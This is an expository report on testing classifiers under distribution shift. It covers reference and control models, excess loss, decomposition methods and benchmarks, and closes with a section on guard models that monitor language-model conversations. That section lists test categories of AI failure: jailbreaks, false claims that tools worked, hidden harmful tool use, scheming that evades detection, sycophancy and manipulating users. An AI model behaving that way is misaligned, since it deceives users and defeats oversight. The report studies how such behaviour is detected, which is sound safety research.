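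The tester needs to state any restriction as a rule that someone else could apply to a single example. "Photographs taken by day" doesn't settle whether photographs taken at dusk or in tunnels count. It is usually best to leave such cases out of both sets, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with ambiguous images, and test them separately later. This makes the training set smaller, so any control model must be trained on the same reduced amount of data.

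A label or timestamp may not be enough to apply the rule, because labels are often wrong and camera clocks may be set to the wrong time. A classifier can search a large collection, but the tester should label a random sample of what it accepts and report how many errors remain. Even a 1% error rate in a reference set of 10 million supposedly daytime pictures could leave 100,000 night pictures for the model to learn from.

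Near-copies of training examples can distort D in either direction. If the held-back reference data contain them, R_P will be too low and D too high. If the shifted set contains them, R_Q and D will both be too low. Consecutive video frames from a car look almost identical, so the car maker should assign whole journeys, rather than single frames, to training or testing.

### Keeping the task and labels the same

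Two datasets can use the same labels with different meanings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found this in two datasets that researchers use to train language models to refuse harmful requests. Each example has a request and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In one dataset, "chosen" only means the safer of the two, and 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe. In the other, "rejected" means less helpful, and 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe.

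If a tester had used the first collection as the reference set and the second as the shifted set, a drop in performance might have come largely from the change in what the labels mean. That would be a concept shift, even if the tester had meant to study only a change of topic. Kumar and colleagues had another language model classify every response under a single safety policy, and kept only the 10,931 of 92,840 pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They also removed training pairs whose request appeared in the validation or test data.

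The reference set and the shifted set should also have the same possible answers. If the reference set has positive, negative and neutral reviews but the shifted set has no neutral ones, the model may score higher on the shifted set merely because the task is easier.

### Changing one factor at a time

Ideally, the shifted set differs from the reference set in only one respect. New photographs of the same objects give the tester the most control, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Searching the web or using an image generator to create the desired scene is cheaper, but either can introduce other changes.

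Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, tested whether a classifier trained on ImageNet could recognise plates on grass. They prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier recognised the plate in only 2% of the results. But the generated plates were almost all empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the grass may not be the only cause of the failure.

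To separate the two changes, the researchers used Textual Inversion, which takes the training images of a class and finds a new "word" that makes the generator produce similar images. With the word for ImageNet's plates, the generator put food on the plates, as in the training images. Accuracy was 90% on these plates with no special setting and 75% when they were on grass. The researchers then asked for empty plates without grass, and accuracy fell to 6%. Under a margin of 20 points, the shift to grass is mitigated and the shift to empty plates is not, so it would have been wrong to attribute the failures on the first set of pictures to the grass.

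The baseline images were also generated. If they had been real photographs, any general oddity in the generated images would have counted towards D. The researchers used CLIP to automatically discard images that lacked the right object or setting. This filter could bias the results, since it may remove pictures in which the object is hard to recognise. Its pass rate also varied by setting, with 62.9% of the beach pictures passing compared with 92.6% of the pictures with no special setting. Checking a random sample of the rejected images by hand would show whether the filter had made the test easier.

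Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two changes coincide. The car maker's road classifier might work at night and in rain but fail on rainy nights, when headlights reflect off the wet road. Testing all four combinations of day or night and dry or wet would reveal this. Vendrow and colleagues tested combinations in the same way to check their result, using real photographs of plates with and without food, on a table and on grass.

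Some shifts unavoidably change several factors at once. A move to a new hospital, for example, changes the patients as well as the machines. The tester can still measure D for the whole move, which may be all the hospital needs to know, but can't attribute the drop to the machines.

### Choosing which shifts to test

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure for choosing among candidate datasets when there isn't time to study them all. The researchers used it to build BOSS, a benchmark for language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The reference set should be large and varied, and the shifted sets should come from different sources and differ from the reference set in meaning. Among the remaining candidates from each source, the researchers give priority to the one that causes the largest drop in performance.

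For judging reviews, they chose Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product as the reference set. They measured how similar two datasets were by converting each text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaging these lists over each dataset, and comparing the averages. They then fine-tuned a language model, T5-large, on the Amazon reviews, where it scored 90.94%, and tested it on the six other datasets.

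| Test dataset | Similarity to Amazon (maximum 100) | Accuracy | Included in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews, two classes) | 86.02 | 95.63% | No |
| DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to be difficult) | 57.30 | 47.38% | Yes |
| Yelp (reviews) | 49.22 | 89.25% | No |
| IMDb (film reviews, two classes) | 36.67 | 92.69% | No |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 33.70 | 75.16% | Yes |
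| SemEval (tweets) | 24.74 | 49.90% | Yes |

Similarity to Amazon poorly predicted how much the model's score would drop. Yelp is less similar to Amazon than DynaSent is, yet the model lost fewer than 2 points on Yelp and more than 43 on DynaSent. Part of the reason is that DynaSent is designed to be difficult for models, so the change of source alone does not explain its low score. Its texts are also shorter, averaging about 14 words compared with 55 for the Amazon test reviews. The high scores on DSC and IMDb also need caution, because neither dataset contains neutral reviews, which makes them easier to classify.

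The selection lowers average accuracy from 75.0% over all six candidate datasets to 57.5% over the three in BOSS. These averages are 15.9 and 33.5 points below the score on Amazon. With a margin of 3 points, all three datasets in BOSS are unmitigated shifts, while the three left out are all mitigated if we ignore the missing neutral class. Someone who saw only the final benchmark might therefore conclude that changing the source of the text always causes failure.

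Yuan and colleagues had other reasons for excluding some datasets. DSC and Yelp came from the same broad kind of source as Amazon, and SST was less similar to Amazon than IMDb was. A benchmark also needs difficult tests, since there is little room to measure further progress on one that models have nearly solved. But if researchers select tests because models fail on them, the results can't be used to estimate how often shifts cause failure. LAION-C has a similar bias because its researchers chose its effects partly for being challenging to current models. OODBench does too, because its researchers tried one to four scoring models and settled on two, the number at which the tested models generally did worst.

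A tester who wants to know which shifts are harmless should therefore list the candidates before running the model and report every result. If there is time to test only a few, choosing them at random or by how likely they are to occur in use avoids favoring the worst cases. A tester who does select the worst cases should measure D again on fresh examples, because some of the largest drops in a small sample will be partly due to chance.

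### Checking that the sets differ

Before training the reference model, the tester should confirm that the intended shift exists. A common method is to train a separate classifier to distinguish the reference set from the shifted test set, as Rabanser and colleagues did when they looked for harmful shifts. If the classifier does no better than chance on examples it was not trained on, the test has detected no difference between the sets.

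Testers usually report the result as an AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for OOD detectors. The classifier gives each example x a score s(x), which is higher the more the example resembles the shifted set. If x_P is a random reference example and x_Q a random shifted one, then

AUC = P(s(x_Q) > s(x_P))

with ties counting as half. Suppose three reference examples have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three shifted examples have scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a reference example with a shifted one, and the shifted one has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and an AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two sets completely.

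Kumar and colleagues used this check on their safety data to show that three standard collections of harmful requests were OOD for their training set. They converted each request to a list of numbers with an existing language encoder, then trained a simple classifier to tell each collection from the training set, using equal numbers of requests from both. They split the data into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 across the three collections. When they trained the classifier to tell two halves of the training set apart, the AUC was 0.503, which shows that the method doesn't detect a shift where none exists. A different encoder gave similar results.

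AUC also depends less on the amount of data than the results of the shift tests described earlier. More examples make the AUC more precise but don't push it towards 1. But it can understate a shift that affects only part of the data. If 10% of the shifted set is completely new and the other 90% matches the reference set, even a perfect classifier has an AUC of only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The tester should therefore look at the highest-scoring examples as well as the AUC.

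A high AUC doesn't show which difference the classifier used. It might separate the pictures by time of day, or by resolution if the night pictures came from a newer, higher-resolution camera. One way to check is to give the classifier only the properties that are supposed to match, such as image size or text length. If it can still separate the sets, the shift has an unwanted component.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the sets by topic, which makes it easier to see what changed. They used a language model to sort every request into a category of harm. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together made up 14% of that data but 39% of the test requests. Most of these topics were therefore rare in training rather than absent, so the shift lies partly within the support of the training data, which can't be seen from the AUC alone.

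### Data inherited from a pretrained model

The main weakness of a controlled reference set is that developers now usually fine-tune a pretrained base and rarely train a model from scratch. If the tester removes every night picture from the fine-tuning data but the base has already learned from thousands of them, the fine-tuned model is not a clean reference model. T5-large in the BOSS experiments and the language models used by Kumar and colleagues were all pretrained. A high AUC for these models therefore shows that the test data differ from the fine-tuning data, but not whether they differ from the pretraining data.

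Training from scratch is the most reliable solution, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that it is possible with tens of millions of images. Each of their larger models took several days to train on four or eight powerful graphics processors. But a model trained on a smaller, restricted set is usually weaker in general, so a stronger model might have coped with the shift. Their results at different sizes help to test this for CLIP. Training from scratch is harder for a language model, which needs an enormous amount of text before it can do most tasks at all, and filtering one topic out of that text is a large project.

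An easier option is to audit the pretraining data, if the developer has published them, but the result is an estimate that depends on the search. The LAION-Natural researchers identified 7.9% of the 200 million web images as renditions using their strict thresholds, and 13.9% using the ordinary ones. Finding many relevant examples is good evidence of contamination, but finding few is less conclusive, because the search may have missed some and even a small percentage of a web-scale collection may be enough to learn from.

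The remaining option is to accept the pretrained base and limit the claim to the fine-tuning data. The tester can say how a particular base performs on the shifted set after fine-tuning without that kind of data. This is often what a developer needs to know, since the product will use the same base. It also helps to run the base on the shifted set before fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues started with models whose safety behaviour others had removed, and these models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of requests on the three collections. The models therefore did not refuse reliably before fine-tuning, though they may have retained relevant knowledge from pretraining that fine-tuning could bring out.

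Hidden exposure to the shifted data usually improves a model's score on that data, as it did for CLIP, so D tends to be too small. A large drop in a pretrained model is still evidence of a problem, because the model failed despite any exposure. A small drop is harder to interpret. If the fine-tuned road classifier does well at night, the tester can call the shift mitigated for that base model and fine-tuning set, but can't conclude that daytime pictures alone would have been enough.

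## Training the reference model and deciding whether the shift caused the drop

Once the reference set and the shifted set are ready, the tester trains the reference model and measures D. A large D means that the model does worse on the shifted set, but the shift may not be the cause. To find out whether it is, the tester has to train a second model for comparison.

### The order of the test

The tester first writes down the measure of performance, the margin, the number of training runs and any subgroups to report separately. The measure should suit the intended use. If most road pictures contain no people, a classifier could miss many pedestrians and still have high overall accuracy, so the car maker should set a limit on misses.

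Next, the tester should choose settings such as the learning rate, the length of training and the score above which the classifier raises an alarm, using only held-back reference data. If the tester picks the length of training that works best at night, night labels have influenced the model, and the result no longer shows how well daytime data alone prepares it. Feng and colleagues followed this rule with their guard models, setting each alarm threshold so that 1% of safe in-distribution conversations exceeded it. When they combined a guard model with an OOD detector, they also chose the detector's weight without using OOD data.

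*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, such as new hospitals, countries and wildlife cameras. Koh and colleagues instead chose settings on a separate validation set with a similar shift, such as photographs from another group of cameras. This suited their goal of high OOD performance, but it gives the model some help that a strict reference model doesn't get.

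The tester then trains the model several times with different random seeds, which determine its starting weights and the order of the training examples. This matters because two runs with the same reference accuracy can differ greatly on shifted data. In Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, a classifier detects tumour tissue in microscope images. Its accuracy at a new hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. With that much variation, the 95% interval for the average would extend about 16 points either way for three runs and about 4.6 points for ten. For the WILDS code-completion task, the standard deviation on new code was only 0.1 points, so a few runs would be enough.

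Finally, the tester runs every trained model on both the held-out reference data and the shifted set, then reports the average D with an interval. Reporting only the best run would make the shift look less harmful than it is.

### The control model and the excess loss

Careless labels or harder pictures in the shifted set can also raise D. Koh and colleagues give an example of harder pictures from a dataset for detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. The training pictures come from Europe and the test pictures from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the wheat is denser in the test fields, a detector will do worse on them even if it was trained on pictures from those same fields.

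To separate such causes from the shift, the tester keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data. The *control model* has the same design, settings and amount of training data as the reference model, but some of its training examples are of the shifted kind. These examples must not appear in the test set. The *excess loss* is the difference between the two models on the shifted set:

E = R_Q(f_P) − R_Q(f_control)

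Hard pictures and random labelling errors affect both models, so they largely cancel out. The drop can then be split into two parts:

D = E + H, where H = R_Q(f_control) − R_P(f_P)

H is the part of the drop that remains after training on shifted data. It is large if the shifted set is hard or badly labelled, and negative if the shifted set is easier than the reference data. D and E can each be above or below the margin, which gives four combinations.

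| | E within the margin | E above the margin |
|---|---|---|
| D within the margin | Mitigated | Mitigated on this test set, but easy data hide a loss due to the shift |
| D above the margin | The shifted data are mostly harder or worse labelled | Unmitigated |

A tester who measures only D will miss the hidden loss in the top right-hand cell. Suppose the reference model gets 90% of the reference data and 88% of the shifted data right, while the control model gets 97% of the shifted data right. D is 2 points, E is 9 and H is −7. With a margin of 5 points, the shift counts as mitigated, since the reference model still performs about as well as before. But this depends on the shifted pictures being easy. The tester should report E next to the verdict, since the same model could fail on night pictures of ordinary difficulty.

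E can be misleading too. If the control model's training data contain only a handful of night pictures, the model may learn little from them, and E will be too small. Training more controls with larger shares of night pictures would show whether E is still growing. Consistent labelling errors make E too large. If the people labelling the night pictures always count cyclists as pedestrians, the control model will learn to do the same. It will then match the test labels more often than the reference model does, so E will rise even if the reference model handles darkness well.

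Under concept shift, no single model can be right on both sets if nothing in an input shows which set it came from. The control model then trades accuracy on one set against accuracy on the other, which makes E too small. One sign of this is that the control does worse than the reference model on reference data. The tester can then train another control on shifted data alone, if there are enough examples.

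### A worked example

Suppose the car maker tests the road classifier on 2,000 daytime pictures and 2,000 night pictures, with a margin of 5 points. The reference model gets 90% of the daytime pictures right and 72% of the night pictures, so D is 18 points. The two sets contain different pictures, so the standard error of D, which measures its uncertainty due to the choice of pictures, is

√(0.90 × 0.10/2000 + 0.72 × 0.28/2000) = 0.0121

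or 1.21 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 2.4 points here, so D lies between about 15.6 and 20.4 points. The whole interval is above the margin, and the car maker now needs the control model to find out why.

The interval for E is usually narrower because both models answer the same night pictures. Let b be the share of pictures that only the reference model gets wrong, and c the share that only the control model gets wrong. Then E = b − c, and its standard error for n pictures is

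√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

The table shows three possible results for the control model.

| Control accuracy at night | b | c | E | 95% interval for E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 19% | 2% | 17 points | 15.1 to 18.9 | Unmitigated |
| 74% | 5% | 3% | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | Mostly harder data |
| 78% | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 4.4 to 7.6 | Undecided |

If the control scores 89%, training on night pictures removes nearly all of the drop, so the shift caused the failure and the car maker should collect night pictures. If the control scores 74%, D is still 18 points, but the shift accounts for only about 2 of them. More night pictures of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. A better camera or more careful labels might help more.

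A control score of 78% leaves the cause undecided, because the interval for E includes the margin. The estimate of 6 points is above the 5-point margin, but the true value could easily be below it. If the estimate and the values of b and c stayed the same, the car maker would need more than 5,200 night pictures to bring the lower end of the interval above 5 points.

A shift is therefore mitigated if the whole interval for D is at or below the margin, and unmitigated if the intervals for D and E are both entirely above it. If the interval for D is entirely above the margin and the interval for E is entirely at or below it, the drop is mostly due to the shifted data being harder. Every other case is undecided, including when the interval for D extends to both sides of the margin.

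These intervals account only for the choice of test pictures. To allow for differences between training runs too, the car maker could train five pairs of reference and control models and calculate E for each pair. Suppose the average is still 17 points and the five values have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error from training is then 1.5/√5, or 0.67 points. Combining this with the 0.95 points from the choice of pictures gives √(0.67² + 0.95²), or about 1.16 points, so the interval widens to between 14.7 and 19.3. It should be slightly wider still, since five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. The verdict doesn't change here, but it might for a result closer to the margin.

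The formulas also assume that the pictures are independent. If the 2,000 night pictures are video frames from 20 journeys, they contain much less information than 2,000 separate scenes. The car maker should then calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole journeys.

### How WILDS chose its comparisons

Koh and colleagues also had to find a fair comparison for each of their ten datasets. They considered five kinds of comparison, which the table describes in this report's terms.

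| Comparison | Training data | Test data | WILDS datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Shifted | Shifted | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Reference and shifted | Shifted | Cell images, wheat, land use, poverty maps |
| Train-to-train | Reference | Reference | Wildlife photographs, tumour images, computer code |
| Average | Reference | All groups together | Online comments, product reviews |
| Random split | Shuffled mixture | Shuffled mixture | Molecules |

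Test-to-test isolates the effect of the shift most directly, but it needs as many labelled examples from the shifted distribution as the original training set has, and none of the datasets had enough. Mixed-to-test is the control model described above. On the wheat pictures, the model trained on both kinds of data scored 63.3% and the one trained on reference data alone scored 49.6%, so E was 13.7 points. E was 16.3 points for classifying land use from satellite images and 9.9 points for the cell images. Harder pictures alone therefore don't explain the low scores on these shifted sets.

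The train-to-train comparison, which gives D, uses the model's score on held-out data from the training distribution as the reference. Koh and colleagues considered this adequate for the wildlife photographs because they had randomly divided a large number of cameras between training and testing, so neither group should be much harder than the other. On a measure that gives every species equal weight, the model's score fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on the test cameras. A tester who can randomly divide many cameras, hospitals or cities could use the same argument instead of training a control model.

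The "average" comparison is weaker evidence that the shift caused the drop. For online comments, the researchers compared accuracy over all comments, 92.2%, with accuracy on the worst demographic group, 56.0%. Some groups may be harder than others for any model, and the worst of several groups will score below the average partly by chance. The large gap still matters to the people in that group, but it doesn't show how much of the failure would disappear with more balanced training data.

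WILDS includes only datasets with large drops, so it can't show how often real shifts reduce performance. Koh and colleagues also list realistic shifts that they left out because performance barely fell. These include a change of location when recognising objects in driving pictures, and a change of user or year when judging Yelp reviews.

### Which kind of shift caused the failure

A developer can't tell what to change just from the verdict that a shift is unmitigated. DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition), Cai and colleagues' method for splitting a drop into three parts, can help.

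The difficulty is that answers can only be compared for inputs that occur in both sets. DISDE therefore constructs a *shared distribution* S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the reference and shifted distributions, its weight in S is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose the road pictures come in three kinds, and the labellers of the shifted set used a slightly different rule for cyclists. The model's error rate then changes even on familiar kinds of picture.

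| Kind of picture | Share of reference set | Share of shifted set | Share of S | Error on reference set | Error on shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 5% |
| Dusk | 25% | 25% | 40% | 8% | 11% |
| Night | 0% | 50% | 0% | Unknown | 30% |

The overall error is 5% on the reference set and 19% on the shifted set, so D is 14 points. DISDE moves from one to the other in three steps:

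- **More of the familiar hard cases.** Keeping the reference answers but changing the mix of pictures from the reference set to S raises the error from 5% to 5.6%, which accounts for 0.6 points.
- **Changed answers.** Keeping the mix of S but changing to the answers in the shifted set raises the error from 5.6% to 7.4%, or 1.8 points.
- **New or rare cases.** Changing the mix from S to the shifted set raises the error from 7.4% to 19%, or 11.6 points.

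Most of this drop comes from night pictures, so collecting more of them should help. If the familiar hard cases had caused most of it, the car maker could have given more weight to dusk pictures already in the training set. If changed answers had caused a large part of it, the car maker would have needed new labels or extra information about each picture. The line between familiar and new cases depends partly on how the tester defines S, and Cai and colleagues advise treating the terms for these two kinds of case as similar in practice.

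Real inputs don't fall into three clear groups, so DISDE trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, much like the one used to check that the sets differ. It weights each reference example by the classifier's probability that the example came from the shifted set, and each shifted example by the probability that it came from the reference set. This gives the most weight to examples that are hard to classify. If the classifier separates the sets almost perfectly, very few examples get much weight, and the estimates become unreliable.

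Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts they had partly constructed, so they knew the cause. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, leaving out education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed much of the drop to changed answers. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

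They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. DISDE attributed most of the drop in accuracy to cases not seen in training, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another version, the training data included all ages but too many young people, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method can also explain why an attempted repair failed. Domain-adversarial training teaches a network to use features that look the same in the training data and the new data. On satellite images, it reduced the part of the drop due to unfamiliar features, but the part due to changed answers grew because the features' relation to the correct answer became less stable. Accuracy on the new images was no better as a result.

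#### Changed answers in tables of data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied DISDE on a larger scale to build a benchmark called WhyShift, using five datasets of census and traffic records to compare states, cities and years. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test populations. According to the introduction, changed answers were the main cause in 80% of these pairs. A more detailed count later in the paper found that they explained over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. These figures don't quite agree, but changed answers were the most common main cause by every figure.

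Liu and colleagues think this happens because tables often omit important variables. A person in California and a person in Puerto Rico with the same age, job and education may have different incomes because of local economic conditions that the census doesn't record. A photograph usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, so the correct answer for a given input should change less often in image data. Applying the result to image classifiers would therefore require further evidence.

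Their measure of harm, relative regret, is closely related to E. It divides the reference model's error on the shifted data by the lowest error that any model of the same type could achieve there, then subtracts 1. If the control models in the worked example were the best possible, relative regret would be 28/11 − 1, or 155%, for the control that scored 89%, and 28/26 − 1, or 8%, for the one that scored 74%. Ratios are useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but they can exaggerate small differences. If the reference model's error is 2% and the lowest achievable error is 1%, relative regret is 100%, although E is only 1 point.

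#### Dividing the drop between several changes

DISDE has only three terms, so it can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a total among several contributors. Suppose error rises by 6 points when only the share of night pictures changes, by 2 points when only the share of rainy pictures changes, and by 14 points when both change. Darkness adds 6 points if it changes first and 12 if it changes after rain, so its Shapley value is the average, 9 points. Rain adds 2 points if it changes first and 8 if it changes after darkness, so its Shapley value is 5 points. The two values add up to the full 14.

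The method estimates the effect of each combination by reweighting existing data, so the changed inputs must lie within the support of the original data. The tester must also have recorded all the relevant variables. They must know which variables cause which, because the same drop can have more than one explanation. If severe illness and an abnormal blood test both become more common, the tester may not be able to tell from the data alone which change led to the other.

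Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the American Midwest, deliberately including too few older people, and tested it on patients from the South. The change in age accounted for 29.5% of the rise in error (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome). They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data, which reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available patients from the South, alone or combined with the original data.

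On Camelyon17's tumour images, the same method attributed most of the drop between hospitals to changes in the images rather than in the answers. This fits the idea that changed answers are less common in image data. However, the researchers assumed a simple causal structure and used features from an existing network instead of the raw images.

### Averages that hide failing subsets

D and E are averages over the shifted set, so they can be small even when there is a serious failure in one part of it. If E is zero for 80% of the pictures and 20 points for the other 20%, the average is 4 points, which is within the margin in the worked example. *When Benchmarks Lie (2026)* reports an example involving classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Researchers removed information from the model's internal activations that helped to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Average performance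 fell by only 1.75 points, but it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another.

Studies of many models had seemed to make this less of a worry. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. When they rescaled the two accuracies and plotted them against each other, the points often lay close to a straight line. R², which is 1 when every point is on the line, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified land use. The models usually still lost accuracy under the shift, but those that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data.

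When this pattern holds, it supports choosing settings on reference data. However, Miller and colleagues found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. This variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so reference accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy under the shift.

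The WhyShift results suggest that the pattern also depends on the kind of shift. The table compares several WhyShift examples and includes the share of the drop that DISDE attributed to changed answers in each.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed answers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.749 |
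| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.038 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.511 |

The fit was much better when a change in the mix of inputs caused most of the drop, but it didn't worsen steadily as the share of changed answers grew. The researchers created the age shift artificially because changes in the mix of inputs were rarely the main cause of the drop in their real data.

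Even when models with higher reference accuracy strongly tend to do better on the shifted data overall, they can do worse on a subset of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called OODSelect to look for such subsets. It records which shifted examples each model in a large collection gets right, then searches for examples on which models with higher reference accuracy tend to have lower accuracy. This could happen if the better models rely more heavily on a shortcut that helps on familiar data.

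Across models, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on chest X-rays from a new hospital system. Within a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays from the new system, the correlation was −0.60. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a set of online comments and a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

When the researchers instead selected the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so these subsets weren't simply the hardest examples. They also tested each subset on models that hadn't been used to select it. The negative correlation on the X-rays weakened but didn't disappear when those models had a completely different architecture.

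The sizes of the subsets don't show what fraction of future X-rays would be affected. OODSelect searches for the examples that produce a negative correlation, and the researchers checked the result with new models but the same images. The result is still good evidence that the models share systematic weaknesses on these images. It is often unclear what the selected images have in common, which makes it hard to find more of them. The method also requires many models, up to 4,200 for a single dataset.

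A tester with only a few models can instead report D and E for groups chosen before the test, such as wet roads or pedestrians far from the camera. Each group needs enough examples to keep the intervals narrow. In a group of 400 pictures, an E of 20 points would have an interval of about 5 points either way if b were 24% and c were 4%. Testing many groups increases the chance of a false result. With ten independent groups and 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 40%, and 99.5% intervals would reduce it to about 5%. If an unexpected group stands out, the tester should confirm the result on fresh examples.

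### Variables missing from language data

An unrecorded variable can make a drop appear to have the wrong cause. In the West Virginia example, the drop appeared to come from changed answers because the model had no information about education. Once the researchers included education, the model worked about as well in both states. A large term for changed answers may therefore mean either that the relation between inputs and answers has really changed or that the tester left out a variable that affects the answer and differs between the two sets.

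*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows why this is especially likely with text. Some relevant facts are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text but are lost when a model converts it to a list of numbers. Reweighting examples using those numbers can't correct for a difference that the numbers don't contain.

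The researchers demonstrated this with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems. They used a standard set of problems as the source and two altered versions as the targets. The simple version mostly changed surface details such as the numbers, while the hard version changed the reasoning needed to solve the problems. They estimated GPT-4.1's performance on the altered problems by reweighting its results on the original ones and adding a correction from a model that predicted its errors. The estimates were too optimistic for both versions, especially the hard one. Most of the language models they used to represent the problems showed almost no difference between the original and hard versions, so the reweighting had little difference to adjust for.

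Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael also derived a limit on the size of this bias:

|bias| ≤ ρ C_Y C_D σν

Here σ measures how badly the available variables predict the model's loss, and ν measures how strongly the method must reweight the data. C_Y represents how much the missing variables would help to predict the loss, C_D represents how much they would help to predict the shift, and ρ represents how closely those two effects are related. The tester can calculate σ and ν, but the other three values depend on unmeasured variables. One way to choose plausible values for them is to hide a known variable and see how much the estimate changes.

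This bias doesn't affect D or E when the tester has correct labels for a representative shifted set, because both then come from the models' actual errors. It does affect estimates of performance made without new labels and attempts to divide D between causes. For language data, the tester should record each text's author, platform and labeller where possible, then repeat the decomposition with and without those variables. If adding one of them shrinks the term for changed answers a lot, the developer should try giving the model that information before paying for a large new set of labels.

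## A full case: safety classifiers for language models

A guard model outputs the probability that a conversation between a user and a language model is unsafe. If that probability is above a threshold, the operator can block the response or send the conversation to a person for review. Developers usually build a guard model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard are published examples.

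If one of these existing models catches a new kind of failure, its training data may already have contained similar conversations. A miss is also ambiguous, because the model may have trained on such conversations without learning to recognise them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models for the MOOD benchmark. Their study follows most steps of a reference-model test but lacks a full control model.

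### The training set and the seven test sets

The researchers took user requests from HH-RLHF, a public collection for training helpful and harmless assistants. A language model answered the requests with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model scored how harmful each answer was. These scores determined the labels of the 85,164 conversations in the guard training set. The benchmark also includes 533,620 general instruction-following examples without safety labels.

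They fine-tuned two families of open models: Gemma 2, with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 or 32 billion. They used the base versions of both, which the developers had not yet trained to act as assistants. An assistant version would have brought its own safety training into the test.

Each of the seven test sets contains one kind of failure that the researchers kept out of the training data. The table's last column shows how often an automated check still found that kind of failure in a sample of the guard training set.

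| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations | Matches in guard training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help after the user works around its safety training | 583 | 2.9% |
| Missing tools | Claims that a software tool worked when it failed or does not exist | 1,458 | 1.4% |
| Hidden tool use | Uses a tool against the user's interests without saying so | 1,488 | 0.7% |
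| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of telling the truth | 2,203 | 0.3% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | 1,499 | 7.8% |

In the first four sets, the prompts are unlike those in the training data. In the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the responses are of a new kind.

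To check the test sets, the researchers described the property that makes each set unusual and asked a language model whether sampled conversations had it. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations did. The test and training conversations also overlapped considerably in length and reading level, so a monitor could not identify the test sets by these features alone.

The 7.8% match rate for controlling responses is the weakest point of this audit. If that rate held across the whole training set and the matches were genuine, more than 6,600 training conversations would contain the failure that the test set is supposed to introduce. Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining matches mostly to mistakes by the judging model. But the mistakes they print are all test conversations that the model failed to match, which doesn't show that its matches in the training data were false. One of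 these, from the sycophancy set, is a plain reply about a recipe that contains no flattery, so the mistake was in the test label rather than the model's judgment.

### What the guard models missed

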